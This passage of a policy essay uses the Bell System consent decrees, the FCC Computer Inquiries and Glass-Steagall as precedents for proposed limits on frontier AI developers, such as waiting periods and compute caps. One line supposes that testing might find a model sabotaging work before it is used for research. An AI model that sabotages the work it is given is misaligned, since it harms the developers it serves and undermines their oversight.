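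The published version of *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) found that the decree led to a lasting increase in invention, but only outside telecommunications. It measured invention by how often later patents cited Bell's. Inventors must cite the patents they build on even when the licence is free, so citations give a rough count of follow-on inventions.

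The comparison group consisted of patents from other companies that matched Bell's in year of publication, technical field and number of citations before 1949. In the 2017 working paper, it contained 70,180 patents, matched with 4,533 from Bell. The two groups were cited at almost the same rate until 1954. Then Bell's pulled ahead, and the gap closed around 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired. In between, every hundred Bell patents received about 13.5 citations a year from other companies, 17 percent more than the 11.5 expected from the comparison group.

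Young and small companies and individual inventors accounted for about 70 percent of the increase in citations to Bell's patents. Their citations rose by 32 percent, while citations by larger or older companies rose by about 6 percent. Before the decree, Bell had preferred to trade licences with firms that had their own patents to offer, which put newcomers at a disadvantage.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. An earlier version of the study, *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation*, estimated that citations rose by 7 percent. *Antitrust and innovation* (2021), the American Economic Association's summary of the published version, values the additional patents at up to $5.8 billion. The working paper reached a similar figure by assuming that nobody would have made any of these inventions without the decree, so that figure is an upper limit.

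The gains appeared in fields such as measuring instruments, audio and video equipment, and motor vehicles. In telephone equipment, the market at issue in the lawsuit, citations hardly rose. Independent manufacturers could now use Bell's patents, but they had almost nobody to sell to, because Bell's operating companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. In 1959 a House subcommittee called the decree "devoid of merit" for leaving this arrangement in place.

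### Was it the licences or the ban?

The study mostly measures the effect of the licences. If Bell's absence from computing had encouraged all inventors in the field to invent more, they would have cited the comparison patents more often too, and the difference between the two groups of patents would not have changed.

General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and ITT already had patent agreements with Bell, so the decree gave them no new access to its patents, but they benefited as much as anyone from the ban on Bell entering other markets. Their citations of Bell's patents did not rise. This suggests that the ban alone did little to make other firms build on Bell's work, though established companies in general responded weakly to the decree.

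The transistor's history suggests that access to patents on standard terms mattered more than the price. Facing the lawsuit, Bell began to offer standard transistor licences in 1952, four years before the decree. More than 100 people from 40 companies attended a nine-day symposium on the technology, and 30 companies then paid $25,000 each as an advance on royalties. From 1953, citations of the transistor patents rose by about half compared with similar patents, and they did not jump when the licences became free in 1956. Watzinger and colleagues caution that no other patent makes a good comparison because the transistor was so unusual.

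The ban may still have helped the licences work. A small company that built a product on Bell's patents knew that Bell could not enter its market and undersell it. In telephone equipment, where Bell remained both a competitor and the main customer, the same free licences had almost no effect. But Bell had not been active in most of the other markets before 1956 either, so the ban only preserved an opening that already existed.

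Bell's follow-on work fell slightly. Its citations of its own patents dropped by 0.6 a year per hundred patents, less than a third of the increase in citations by other companies.

### A line that would not hold

The decree tied AT&T's permitted business to regulation, so the scope of the ban depended on what the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) chose to regulate. This caused little trouble while people brought their work to standalone computers. By the 1960s, customers were sending work to computers over telephone lines from distant terminals, and the telephone network itself had begun to use computers. In 1966 the FCC opened the first of three Computer Inquiries to decide which of these activities counted as communications.

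The FCC's 1971 rules classified a service by what the computer did. The FCC regulated a service as communications if the computer switched messages or circuits, and left it to the market if the computer processed data. Because data processing was unregulated, the decree kept AT&T out of it. Other telephone companies could sell data processing, but only under "maximum separation" from their telephone business, so that telephone customers would not pay for it. The FCC would decide mixed cases individually, based on which function was predominant.

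Mixed cases soon became normal. A computer might receive an order from a shop's terminal, store it overnight, convert it to another format and send it on to a warehouse. It would then have both carried a message and processed data, with no obvious way to measure which it did more of. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit wrote in *Computer & Communications Industry Ass'n v. Federal Communications Commission* (1982) that new technology made the rules nearly obsolete while the FCC was still putting them into effect. The FCC opened a second inquiry in 1976, five years after adopting the rules.

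In 1980 the FCC drew a new line, between basic and enhanced services, which Cannon, an FCC lawyer, explains in *Where Internet Service Providers and Telephone Companies Compete*, a guide to the rules. A basic service offers "pure transmission capability", so the customer's information arrives unchanged. In an enhanced service, a computer changes the information, adds to it or responds to the user's commands. The overnight order is an enhanced service because the computer changed its format, and nobody has to decide which function was predominant. The FCC would regulate the charges for all basic services but no enhanced ones. It also stopped regulating the prices of telephones and terminals, which customers could now buy separately.

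This line lasted much longer and still governed the field in 2001, with internet access on the enhanced side. It depended on whether the information had changed on the way, which an engineer could check, whereas the first line had required a judgement about a service's main purpose. Cannon (2003) concludes in *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries* that the FCC's decisions contributed to the internet's success.

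The new line put AT&T at risk of violating either the FCC's order or the 1956 decree. The FCC wanted AT&T to compete in enhanced services, but the Justice Department argued that the decree forbade it to offer services without regulated charges. AT&T asked the court in New Jersey what the decree meant, and in September 1981 the judge sided with AT&T. He reasoned that charges for these services remained "subject to public regulation" because the FCC could still step in, even if it relied on competition to keep them fair.

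The judge used smoke alarms to illustrate how difficult other cases could be. An alarm wired to the telephone network to alert the fire station would probably be part of a communications system, so AT&T could offer it, but the same alarm without the wire might be prohibited. He declined to rule on such examples.

Twenty-five years after the decree, AT&T could therefore sell computing services under its original wording. A settlement replaced the decree in 1982 and led to the breakup of the Bell System in 1984.

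### From separate subsidiaries to accounting rules

The FCC let AT&T into enhanced services only through a "fully separated subsidiary". The subsidiary needed its own officers, staff, premises, marketing and software. It could not share computers with the telephone network or own any transmission lines, and it had to buy access to the network on the same terms as its competitors. The FCC wanted to stop AT&T from secretly subsidizing the subsidiary or giving its rivals poor connections, the usual abuses of a telephone monopoly.

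The separation was expensive by design, since AT&T had to pay twice for things that one company could have shared. It also made new services harder to build into the network itself. FCC commissioner James Quello suspected from the start that the agency had put up "too many structural barriers" out of caution. Other telephone companies only had to keep separate accounts and charge their own enhanced services the public price for using their lines.

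In its third inquiry, in 1986, the FCC extended this approach to AT&T and the regional companies created by the breakup. They could now run enhanced services inside the telephone company. In exchange, they had to follow accounting rules, submit to independent audits, announce changes to the network and offer competitors comparable connections. The FCC called these safeguards "less intrusive" than separation and believed they would prevent the same abuses.

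In 1990 a federal appeals court struck down the new rules. The FCC acknowledged in a later order that the court had found the commission had not sufficiently justified giving up separation. The FCC tried again, and by 2001 a regional company could choose between a separate subsidiary and the lighter safeguards.

Accounting rules suited this problem because the main abuse involved money. If a company charged telephone customers for a computer that served another business, an auditor could check the telephone accounts for that cost. An auditor could check a compute cap on AI developers in a similar way, by counting hours of chip use. A waiting period is harder to check through accounts, because an hour of an engineer's work costs the same whichever model helped with it.

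### Slower, or somewhere else?

Computing grew quickly without Bell. Nobody can know whether it would have grown faster with Bell, but the patent evidence suggests that the decree as a whole did more to spread invention to other firms than to slow it. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, credited the 1949 lawsuit with allowing the independent semiconductor industry "to really get started". Departing staff also took some knowledge with them, including William Shockley, one of the transistor's inventors, who left Bell in 1956 to found a company in Palo Alto. However, Watzinger and colleagues found that the extra citations came from inventors with no connection to Bell, which again suggests that the licences mattered more than the departures.

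This is a warning for a rule meant to slow a field down, but the comparison is imperfect. Bell led in research but never in selling computers. In the early 1950s IBM had about 90 percent of the market for punch-card machines, the forerunners of office computers, according to *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit*, a chapter on the AT&T case in History of Computer Communications. The decree kept out a possible competitor but left IBM free to continue. Amodei's proposed law would restrict all the leading AI developers at once, so the work could move only to companies well behind them or outside the law's reach.

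Bell also had to license the results of decades of research to outsiders, whereas no version of the waiting period would make an AI developer share its methods. Howard's proposal to let everyone except the top model's maker use it for AI research is closer to the 1956 settlement.

The length of the restriction matters as well. Bell could not enter young electronics companies' markets for a quarter of a century. A 60-day wait gives an outsider almost no time to catch up, but a capability freeze lasting years could give it plenty, especially if the restricted companies' methods leaked or their researchers left for firms the rule did not cover.

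## The regional Bell companies under the 1982 decree

In 1982 AT&T and the Justice Department agreed on a new decree to replace the one from 1956. It allowed AT&T into computing but made it give up its local telephone companies. These were regrouped into seven regional companies, which could not offer long-distance service or information services, or manufacture equipment. A court later ruled that "manufacture" included design and development, so the regional companies could do research but could not turn it into products. The decree is therefore the closest older parallel to a rule on what AI developers may do in their own laboratories.

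### What the settlement separated

The Justice Department had sued AT&T again in 1974. Long-distance competitors complained that Bell's local companies gave them worse connections than they gave AT&T's own long-distance business. The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Telecommunications Equipment Research and Manufacturing Competition Act of 1990* (1990), a report in favour of lifting the manufacturing ban, lists the accusations about equipment. Bell's telephone companies were accused of buying from Western Electric whatever the price or quality, and of subsidising it with telephone customers' money. AT&T was accused of designing the network so that only Western Electric's products would fit.

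The two sides settled about three weeks before the trial was due to end. On 1 January 1984 AT&T gave up 22 local companies, along with almost three-quarters of its assets. It kept its long-distance business, Western Electric and Bell Labs. The settlement was meant to separate the local monopoly from competitive businesses. But each regional company still controlled local telephone service in its area, so if it entered a new market, it could have treated rivals there as AT&T had.

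Section II(D) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982) barred the regional companies from carrying calls between local calling areas, making telephone equipment, or offering information services, which meant storing, processing or supplying information that customers could reach over a telephone line. A final clause barred almost everything else except local telephone service. Managers had to sign a certificate acknowledging that a violation could lead to a fine or prison, and the Justice Department could inspect a company's records and interview its staff.

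AT&T and the department had wanted these bans to be permanent. Judge Harold Greene, who had to approve the settlement, insisted on changes that let the companies publish the Yellow Pages and sell telephones made by others. They could also apply for a waiver, and the department promised to report every three years on whether the bans were still needed.

To have a restriction removed under Section VIII(C), a company had to show "no substantial possibility" that it could use its monopoly to impede competition in the market it wanted to enter. This required a prediction, and any doubt counted against the company. Amodei's proposed waiting period has the opposite default, since it would expire after 60 to 90 days unless the agency lengthened it.

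### Does "manufacture" include design?

The decree did not define "manufacture". The regional companies took it to mean the physical making of a product, and several began to design equipment or formed joint ventures with manufacturers. In April 1985 AT&T and other companies complained to the Justice Department, which refused to act. AT&T took the question to court two years later.

Greene (1987), in *United States of America v. Western Electric Company*, ruled on 3 December 1987 that the manufacturing ban covered design and development as well as fabrication, and that it extended to software integral to the equipment. Greene reasoned that design had mattered even more than fabrication to the behaviour that led to the lawsuit. AT&T could shut out a rival's switch by designing the network around its own switch, regardless of which factory built AT&T's switch.

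The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit agreed in *United States of America v. Western Electric Company* (1990). It described how a regional company could obey a ban that covered only fabrication and still commit the abuse the ban was meant to prevent. The company could use its private knowledge of its network to design a product nobody else offered, hire a factory to build it, and then buy it at an inflated price. Telephone customers could end up paying the difference through their regulated charges.

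The same reasoning applies to a rule on AI research. The stage a regulator can see most easily, such as a factory or a full training run, may matter less than the technical choices made before it. A rule that covers those choices is harder to evade, but it also restricts much more of engineers' ordinary work.

The companies disliked the 1987 ruling, which BellSouth said "just about slams the door" on the rapid development of new services for homes and small businesses (*Judge Limits Right of Baby Bell Firms to Manufacture*, Los Angeles Times). The Justice Department had argued that nobody could set workable boundaries. Greene disagreed, and ruled that the companies could design a telephone network but not the products used in it.

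The companies waited until February 1990 for a final answer, nearly five years after AT&T's first complaint. The appeals court noted that the parties had included design in the ban partly to avoid later disputes about compliance.

### Research allowed, development forbidden

According to the Senate committee, the ruling "effectively drew a line between R (research) and D (development)". A regional company could do applied research and publish a generic specification stating what a type of product had to do, but it could not design a particular product that met the specification. For example, if its engineers found a way to send data faster over copper wire, they could describe the signals a modem should send and receive, but another company had to design the modem.

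Software was harder to classify. A company could write programs for its network, but not for the equipment installed in it. Since a telephone network consists largely of such equipment, a program that managed calls across several switches could seem to fall into either category.

The regional companies did much of their research together. The decree let them share a central organisation for engineering and other services, which became Bellcore, based in Livingston, New Jersey. Andrews's *Psst! Want to Buy a Research Lab?* reported that by the mid-1990s Bellcore had 6,000 employees and an annual budget of $1 billion, and that its owners had put it up for sale. Some of the owners had begun to see one another as rivals. Four of the seven companies had also set up their own research laboratories by 1990.

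This arrangement probably helped outside manufacturers. The decree barred the regional companies from favouring AT&T over other suppliers when they bought equipment, set standards or shared technical information. Every manufacturer could learn from a generic specification what the companies wanted to buy, whereas the old Bell System could reserve that information for Western Electric.

However, the companies often could not tell which work was legal. Ameritech had hired David Systems to develop and produce a system for linking office computers, and Tech Monitor listed this agreement among those most at risk from the 1987 ruling. Tech Monitor also described the ban as covering research, so the line between legal and banned work was not obvious even to the trade press.

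Bell Atlantic gave the court a detailed description of its engineering and software work to find out whether the decree allowed it. The court answered that some of the work "may be forbidden" and could lead to enforcement proceedings. It did not say which activities, and sent Bell Atlantic to the Justice Department for guidance. The department refused to give any, saying it had neither the obligation nor the resources to do so.

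The Senate committee argued that this uncertainty, combined with severe penalties, discouraged the companies from doing any research. They also had less reason to invest in discoveries that only other firms could turn into products. In 1987 they spent about 1.4 percent of their revenue on research and development, while high-technology firms typically spent 6 to 8 percent.

That comparison exaggerates the effect of the ban. Telephone companies earn most of their revenue from running networks, so one would expect them to spend a smaller share of it on research than a company that designs computers. The regional companies still spent more than $1 billion on research in 1988. By then AT&T's research budget had grown from $2 billion in 1983 to about $2.7 billion, so the companies of the former Bell System together spent almost twice as much as before the breakup.

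The ban also let a regional company manufacture abroad as long as it sold the products abroad. The committee thought this unfortunately encouraged companies to do overseas what they could not do at home. A similar exception would undermine a rule on AI research more seriously, because a developer could do the research in a foreign office and bring the resulting model back over the internet.

### A judge as regulator

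Disputes began before the breakup took effect. In December 1983 Bell Atlantic won a contract to sell the federal government about 200,000 telephone sets that the government had been leasing. AT&T asked the court to find that this violated the decree, according to the ruling in *United States v. Western*.

The Justice Department reviewed the companies' waiver requests before they went to Greene. The companies had submitted about 160 by late January 1987, or roughly one a week since the breakup. Of these, 103 had received a decision, 30 were waiting at the department and 13 at the court. Greene said there had been more requests than the court expected.

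Greene generally allowed the companies to enter businesses unrelated to telephones, as long as such ventures brought in no more than 10 percent of a company's revenue. By January 1987 he had refused only one request that the department supported. Requests to enter the three main forbidden markets were much less successful. He rejected the earliest of these because the companies had not tried to show that conditions had changed since the breakup.

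Greene could refuse a waiver even when the companies and the government agreed on it. All seven regional companies asked to centralise signalling, the exchange of messages that sets up a long-distance call. Greene refused, and the government joined the companies in an appeal, according to Silberman's opinion for the appeals court.

In its first three-year review, in February 1987, the Justice Department recommended ending the manufacturing ban. It argued that the breakup had replaced one dominant buyer with eight, and that no regional company bought enough equipment to control the market. Greene answered that the seven regional companies together still bought about 70 percent of the country's telecommunications equipment, and that if each bought from its own factories, the market would soon look much as it had before the breakup. He kept the bans on manufacturing and long-distance service,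 but let the companies enter businesses outside telecommunications without a waiver.

The appeals court upheld the manufacturing ban in April 1990 but found that Greene had been wrong to require an unforeseen change in circumstances, since the test was only whether the company could harm competition. Greene also could not weigh consumers' other interests or the country's position in international trade. A regulator with a wider mandate could have considered whether the ban did more harm than good.

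By mid-1990 the companies had filed more than 200 requests. Greene handled them with the help of a few law clerks, alongside a normal load of other cases, and called the work "a considerable personal burden". Kearney (1999), in *From the Fall of the Bell System to the Telecommunications Act*, describes telecommunications in these years as regulated "under Judge Greene". The waits grew longer, and by the early 1990s a request could take years to pass through the department and the court.

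A delay of that length would defeat the purpose of a short restriction on AI. Under a 60-day waiting period, a developer would need an answer about a doubtful project within days. If the answer took longer than 60 days, the developer could wait for the restriction to expire. But under a long freeze, slow decisions would help the regulator hold back research, because the ban would stay in place until someone granted permission.

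Enforcement also suffered because, from 1987, the Justice Department had to police a manufacturing ban that it wanted to abolish. Greene found that AT&T and others were right to complain about lax enforcement, and he accused the FCC chairman of urging the Bell companies not to comply. The chairman denied this and said he had meant that they should use lawful procedures to change the order.

### The NYNEX case

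In May 1990 the government prosecuted one of the regional companies, NYNEX, for criminal contempt of court. NYNEX had bought the software firm Telco Research in April 1986. Telco already had a contract with the long-distance company MCI, which used Telco's software to design telephone networks for large customers.

MCI mailed tapes of a customer's calling patterns to Telco's office in Nashville. Telco's staff converted the data where necessary and loaded it onto a computer there. MCI's staff then connected to the computer by telephone, used Telco's program to design a network and retrieved the results. NYNEX argued that MCI was in effect leasing a computer, and the decree allowed the regional companies to supply equipment. The prosecution argued that Telco was storing and processing information for a customer, which the decree prohibited.

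In *United States v. Nynex Corp*, Greene (1993) accepted the prosecution's argument and convicted the company. Telco owned the computer, kept it in its own office and controlled who could use it. The case also depended on what NYNEX's managers knew. Two of them testified that a company lawyer had told them the service was illegal, and the lawyer recalled describing it as "sailing too close to the wind".

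The lawyer had consulted the Justice Department, which, according to Greene, answered that NYNEX would have to transfer the computer to MCI and move it out of Telco's office. NYNEX did neither. It quickly closed a similar service that made less money, but kept the MCI service going for ten months after buying Telco and stopped only when it learned of the government's investigation.

Greene fined NYNEX $1 million. The seven companies together had more than $75 billion in annual revenue, so the fine was less than an hour's revenue for an average one. The conduct he fined NYNEX for had since become legal, because he had lifted the ban on information services in 1991.

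The appeals court reversed the conviction in November 1993. Edwards (1993), in *U.S. v. NYNEX Corp*, explained that to establish criminal contempt, the government had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the order was clear and reasonably specific, that the defendant violated it, and that the violation was willful. In the appeals court's view, Greene had treated the managers' fear that the service was illegal as proof that the decree clearly prohibited it. Deliberately taking a legal risk because a rule is unclear does not make the rule any clearer.

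The decision exposes a problem for criminal penalties in an AI law. If an engineer wrote in an internal message that a project "probably counts as capabilities research" and continued with it, the message would help prove that the engineer acted knowingly, but not that the law clearly covered the project. Contempt concerns court orders, but American courts also require criminal statutes to give fair notice of what they forbid. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if the law named the restricted model and listed the prohibited tasks.

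Civil penalties require less proof than criminal prosecution. In 1991 another regional company, US West, agreed to pay $10 million to settle claims that it had violated the decree. A regulator could use such penalties for doubtful cases and reserve prosecution for clear ones, such as running a forbidden model on hidden computers.

### From a waiver to a checklist

The ban on information services was the first of the three to end. In 1987 and 1988 Greene allowed the companies to provide "gateways", which connected customers to other firms' information. The appeals court ruled in April 1990 that Greene had used the wrong standard when he refused to lift the rest of the ban. Because neither AT&T nor the government opposed lifting it, the test was whether doing so would serve the public interest. Greene reluctantly lifted the ban in July 1991.

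The ban on long-distance service lasted until Congress replaced the decree. The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *Antitrust and Communications Reform Act of 1994*, would have had the companies apply to the Attorney General and the FCC. In April 1995 the Justice Department asked the court to change the decree "to Permit a Trial", according to the department's list of filings in *U.S. v. Western Electric Company, Inc., et al*. The Telecommunications Act became law on 8 February 1996, and Greene ended the decree as of that date.

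The Act let the regional companies offer long-distance service outside their home regions immediately. To offer it at home, a company had to apply to the FCC one state at a time and show that it had opened its local network to competitors. The Act listed 14 requirements, such as leasing rivals the lines into customers' homes, letting customers keep their telephone numbers when they changed provider, and giving competitors access to its poles and underground ducts. The FCC had to consult the Justice Department and the state's regulator and decide within 90 days.

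Checking whether a rival can lease a line is easier than predicting whether a company will abuse its monopoly. The checklist also gave the companies a reason to cooperate, because they had to open their networks before they could earn money from long-distance calls. It was still demanding, and the first approval, for Bell Atlantic in New York, came only in December 1999. The companies did not have approval in every state until late 2003.

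A company also had to keep meeting the conditions after it received permission. Competitors could complain to the FCC that it no longer met them. Under the FCC's rule *Complaints filed pursuant to 47 U.S.C. 271(d)(6)(B)* (2009), the agency had 90 days to resolve the complaint unless both sides agreed to waive the deadline. This addressed the risk that a company would comply only until it received permission.

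An AI law could use a checklist in place of a fixed wait. Before using a new model for capabilities research, a developer might have to give outside evaluators access, pass specified security tests and fix any sabotage found in testing. The length of the delay would then depend on the developer's own work, and that work would add some safety beyond the delay itself. But the telephone checklist worked because Congress knew what made a network open, and researchers do not yet agree on tests that would show a model to be safe for this use.

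The Act also moved the ban's line between research and development, dropping the part that had been hardest to define. The regional companies could immediately do research related to manufacturing and work closely with manufacturers on equipment design, but they still needed approval for long-distance service before they could manufacture.

### What the breakup did for invention

*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) found that American inventors' telecommunications patents rose by 19 percent after the breakup. Companies unrelated to Bell produced the increase, and the inventions became more diverse. Bell Labs' output fell by about 100 patents a year, according to ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023), but Bell's successors produced as many of the most important inventions as before.

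ProMarket attributes the growth to new opportunities to sell. The regional companies no longer had to buy from Western Electric, and they did buy elsewhere. The Senate committee's figures support this. Northern Telecom, a Canadian company, increased its share of the American market for exchange switches by about 20 percent a year between 1984 and 1989, while AT&T's sales of these switches grew by only 2.3 percent a year.

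The manufacturing ban's role in this is uncertain because the ban took effect at the same time as the breakup. Before 1984 the Bell System bought about 80 percent of the country's exchange and transmission equipment, and about 80 percent of those purchases came from Western Electric. That left about 64 percent of the market closed to outside manufacturers. After the breakup each regional company bought about 10 percent of the country's equipment. If one company had made all its own equipment, it would have closed only that 10 percent to others, but all seven doing so would have closed 70 percent.

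Greene thought they would probably all try. The Senate committee doubted it, because a new switch cost too much to develop for a manufacturer to recover the money from a single regional company. The manufacturer would have needed competitive products to win outside customers. The Justice Department conceded that the companies' entry would close off about 5 to 15 percent of the market. If that estimate was right, the breakup itself created most of the new opportunities, and the ban on manufacturing added a little more.

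The evidence that the ban harmed the equipment industry is weaker than the ban's opponents claimed. The committee pointed out that the United States went from a trade surplus of more than $800 million in communications equipment in 1981 to a deficit of $2.6 billion in 1988. But $2.4 billion of that deficit came from equipment for customers' premises, mainly cheap goods such as telephones and answering machines, which the committee admitted the regional companies were unlikely to make. American inventors' share of US telecommunications patents also fell, from 58 percent in 1980 to 48 percent in 1988. This is compatible with the 19 percent increase that Watzinger and Schnitzer found, since American patenting can grow while Japanese patenting grows faster.

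Long-distance prices also fell after the breakup, partly because of competition and partly because regulators were cutting the access charges that long-distance carriers paid to local companies. The fall in prices is therefore not a measure of the benefit of keeping the regional companies out of the long-distance market. Those companies argued that their entry would have reduced prices further.

### Voice mail

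Voice mail is a better example of a technology that the restrictions held back. The Justice Department had said in 1982 that storing customers' voices would count as an information service. A regional company could therefore sell a customer an answering machine that another company had designed and built, but could not store the same message on a computer at the telephone exchange. Greene removed this obstacle in March 1988 with a ruling that Greene said "greatly relieves restrictions" on transmitting information services, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regional Phone Firm Curbs Must Remain, Greene Says*.

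The economist Jerry Hausman estimated in 1997 that voice mail was worth more than $1 billion a year to American consumers by 1994, and argued that regulation had delayed it for about a decade. The 1982 decree can account for only about four of those years, from the breakup to the 1988 ruling. The FCC's rules on separate subsidiaries caused the earlier delay. Multiplying $1 billion by the length of the delay would overstate the loss, because computer storage was much more expensive in 1984 than in 1994 and fewer people would have bought the service.

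The ban had such different effects on voice mail and equipment because the regional companies were easier to replace in equipment. Northern Telecom and dozens of smaller manufacturers were ready to supply switches and telephones. Voice mail was different because the regional companies controlled the exchanges. A service at the exchange could answer a call whenever the line was busy, which an answering machine at home could not do, and an independent voice-mail firm needed the local company's cooperation to offer this.

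A waiting period for every frontier developer would be more like the ban on voice mail than the ban on making equipment, because few other companies have the models and chips to take over the work.

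## American banks kept out of the securities business, 1933 to 1999

The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 applied to thousands of banks, whereas the Bell decrees applied to one group of companies. Congress left the act's key term undefined, and regulators and courts spent decades deciding what it meant. By the time Congress repealed the main restriction in 1999, banks had already returned to much of the securities business.

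### The four sections

Congress acted after the stock market crash of 1929 and several waves of bank failures. A Senate investigation had found that large banks owned securities companies that speculated in the banks' own shares and unloaded unwanted securities on depositors. "Glass-Steagall" usually refers to four sections of the Banking Act of 1933, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Glass-Steagall Act* explains:

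- Section 16 stopped banks from underwriting most securities, which means buying a new issue from the company that creates it and reselling it to investors. Banks could still underwrite and trade some types, mainly government bonds.
- Section 20 stopped a bank from having an affiliate, a company under the same ownership, that was "engaged principally" in the securities business.
- Section 21 stopped securities firms from taking deposits.
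- Section 32 stopped banks and securities firms from sharing directors, officers or employees.

J.P. Morgan & Co. did both commercial and investment banking, so it soon had to split. The bank kept the name, and some of its partners left to found the investment bank Morgan Stanley. Together the two firms could still do everything the old one had done, and the law did not limit how large either could grow.

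The Act barred a bank from underwriting any corporate bonds, but it allowed the bank's affiliates to underwrite some, as long as they were not "engaged principally" in that business.

Banks had little reason to test that phrase until the 1970s. Then inflation pushed market interest rates above the legal limit on what banks could pay depositors, and savers moved their money to funds run by securities firms. Large companies began to borrow by selling short-term debt, called commercial paper, instead of taking out bank loans. Banks asked their regulators for permission to enter these markets.

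The courts made it easier for regulators to agree. In 1971 the Supreme Court stopped banks from offering a product that resembled a mutual fund, but it also wrote that courts should give great weight to a regulator's reasonable interpretation of the law. The regulator in that case had offered none. After that, regulators attached long legal explanations to their decisions, and courts upheld most of those decisions.

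### From 5 percent to 25 percent

In 1987 the Federal Reserve, which supervises the companies that own banks, allowed three of them to underwrite forbidden securities through an affiliate. It first had to decide what "engaged principally" meant. According to the Federal Reserve Board's *Revenue Limit on Bank-Ineligible Activities of Subsidiaries of Bank Holding Companies* (1996), one of the banks argued that an affiliate's principal activity was its largest one, which would have allowed forbidden securities to make up nearly half of the affiliate's business. The Board decided that any "substantial" activity was a principal one, and that an activity became substantial at between 5 and 10 percent of an affiliate's gross revenue. It initially set the limit at 5 percent.

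Banks could trade government bonds themselves, so an affiliate's revenue from those bonds did not count towards the 5 percent limit. It still counted towards the affiliate's total revenue, so an affiliate could do more of the forbidden business by trading more government bonds.

If an affiliate earns $95 million a year from government bonds, a 5 percent limit lets it earn another $5 million from corporate bonds, because the limit applies to its total revenue of $100 million. If permitted revenue is E and the limit is r, the most it can earn from otherwise forbidden securities is E × r / (1 − r). If the parent company then moves business that earns another $95 million in permitted revenue into the affiliate from elsewhere in the group, the allowance doubles to $10 million, even though the group as a whole does nothing new.

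| Permitted revenue in the affiliate | 5% limit | 10% limit | 25% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $95 million | $5 million | $10.6 million | $31.7 million |
| $190 million | $10 million | $21.1 million | $63.3 million |

Raising the limit from 5 to 25 percent multiplies the allowance by more than six. If the permitted revenue also doubles, the allowance grows to almost thirteen times its original size.

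Banks did pad their affiliates in this way. Officials of regional banks told the General Accounting Office that they had to move in activities that made little business sense together, just to make the affiliate large enough (*Bank Powers*, 1990). The largest banks had an easier time because they already traded government bonds on a huge scale. *Risk and Return of Banks' Section 20 Securities Affiliates* (Kwan, 1998) found that affiliates that were official dealers in government securities held an average of $20 billion in trading assets, against $428 million for the others.

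Revenue was also a poor measure of how much underwriting a bank did. In the second quarter of 1989, the affiliates underwrote $36.2 billion of forbidden securities. Nearly all of it was commercial paper, which earns very small fees, so this business brought in only about 3 percent of their $1.5 billion in revenue, or roughly $45 million.

The Board raised the limit to 10 percent in September 1989, having already allowed some affiliates to handle corporate bonds and shares. These earned much higher fees than commercial paper, so affiliates used up their allowance faster. Changes in interest rates also raised the forbidden share of revenue at some affiliates whose business had not changed. In 1993 the Board offered a version of the test that corrected for interest rates, but only five affiliates were using it in 1996 because it required expensive, complicated systems. That year the Board also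 reclassified the interest on most highly rated bonds as permitted revenue, which loosened the limit without changing the percentage.

In December 1996 the Board raised the limit to 25 percent. It argued that the 10 percent limit was stricter than the law required, since the same amount of underwriting now produced more revenue. The Securities Industry Association, which represented the banks' competitors, objected that 25 percent of a company's business was plainly substantial. It also warned that banks would stop supporting a new law once the Board had given them most of what they wanted. The Board replied that an activity was not a principal one if three-quarters of the company's business came from other activities.

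The Board enforced the limit, and in 1996 it took action against Swiss Bank Corporation for exceeding it. But it never thought the limit necessary for safety. Its vice chairman, Johnson (1990), told Congress that the Board had imposed it "for legal, not prudential, reasons" and would not otherwise have set one. For safety, the Board relied on capital requirements and on rules that restricted lending, shared staff and joint marketing between a bank and its affiliate. It relaxed some of these rules in 1996 too.

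*Cracking the Glass-Steagall Barriers* (Kwan 1997) reports that even under the 10 percent limit, two of the ten largest underwriters of American corporate debt in early 1996 belonged to banking groups. Those groups had mostly built their affiliates from scratch, because an established securities firm would have exceeded the limit immediately. Buying one became realistic when the limit rose to 25 percent.

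### The merger and the repeal

In April 1998 Citicorp, one of the largest American banks, agreed to merge with Travelers, a financial group that owned the investment bank Salomon Smith Barney. Salomon Smith Barney could operate as an affiliate under the 25 percent limit, although people often remember this merger as the one that broke Glass-Steagall. The larger legal obstacle was Travelers' insurance business, which the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 did not let a bank's parent company keep. That law gave a new parent company two years to sell such a business, and the Federal Reserve could extend the deadline to five years. The merger went ahead that autumn, and the new company, Citigroup, then had a strong reason to get the law changed before the deadline.

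In November 1999, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act repealed sections 20 and 32 of the Glass-Steagall Act, so banks and securities firms could belong to the same group without any revenue limit. It also let these groups own insurers. Sections 16 and 21 stayed in force. By March 2000, banking groups already had 51 securities subsidiaries, including Salomon Smith Barney, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act and Financial Integration* (2000).

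### Banks that were not "banks"

While banks were trying to enter the securities business, securities firms and retailers were trying to enter banking. But the Bank Holding Company Act required any company that controlled a bank to accept supervision by the Federal Reserve and give up most business unrelated to banking. The Act also restricted expansion into other states.

The reach of the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 depended on what counted as controlling a bank. The Act at first exempted companies that owned only one bank. There were about 117 of these in 1956, mostly small local businesses. By the end of 1969 there were more than 890, and their banks held 43 percent of all deposits in insured commercial banks (Omarova and Tahyar 2011, *That Which We Call a Bank*). The largest banks had reorganised themselves to fit the exemption, and Congress ended it in 1970.

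The same amendments opened another gap. Since 1966 the Act had defined a bank as an institution that accepted deposits the customer had a legal right to withdraw on demand. In 1970 Congress narrowed the definition to institutions that also made commercial loans, meaning loans to businesses. It apparently did so to benefit a single Boston trust company, which managed wealthy families' money and made no such loans.

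A company could now own a firm that looked like a bank to customers, as long as that firm gave up one of the two activities. Most of these "nonbank banks" took deposits and lent to consumers but not to businesses. That suited retailers such as Sears and J.C. Penney, which wanted to finance their customers' purchases and had no interest in business lending. The securities firm Merrill Lynch used one to process cheques and card payments. Deposits at Sears's nonbank bank grew from $27 million to $1.05 billion within a year. By 1987 companies had set up more than 200 nonbank banks and had applied for over 200 more.

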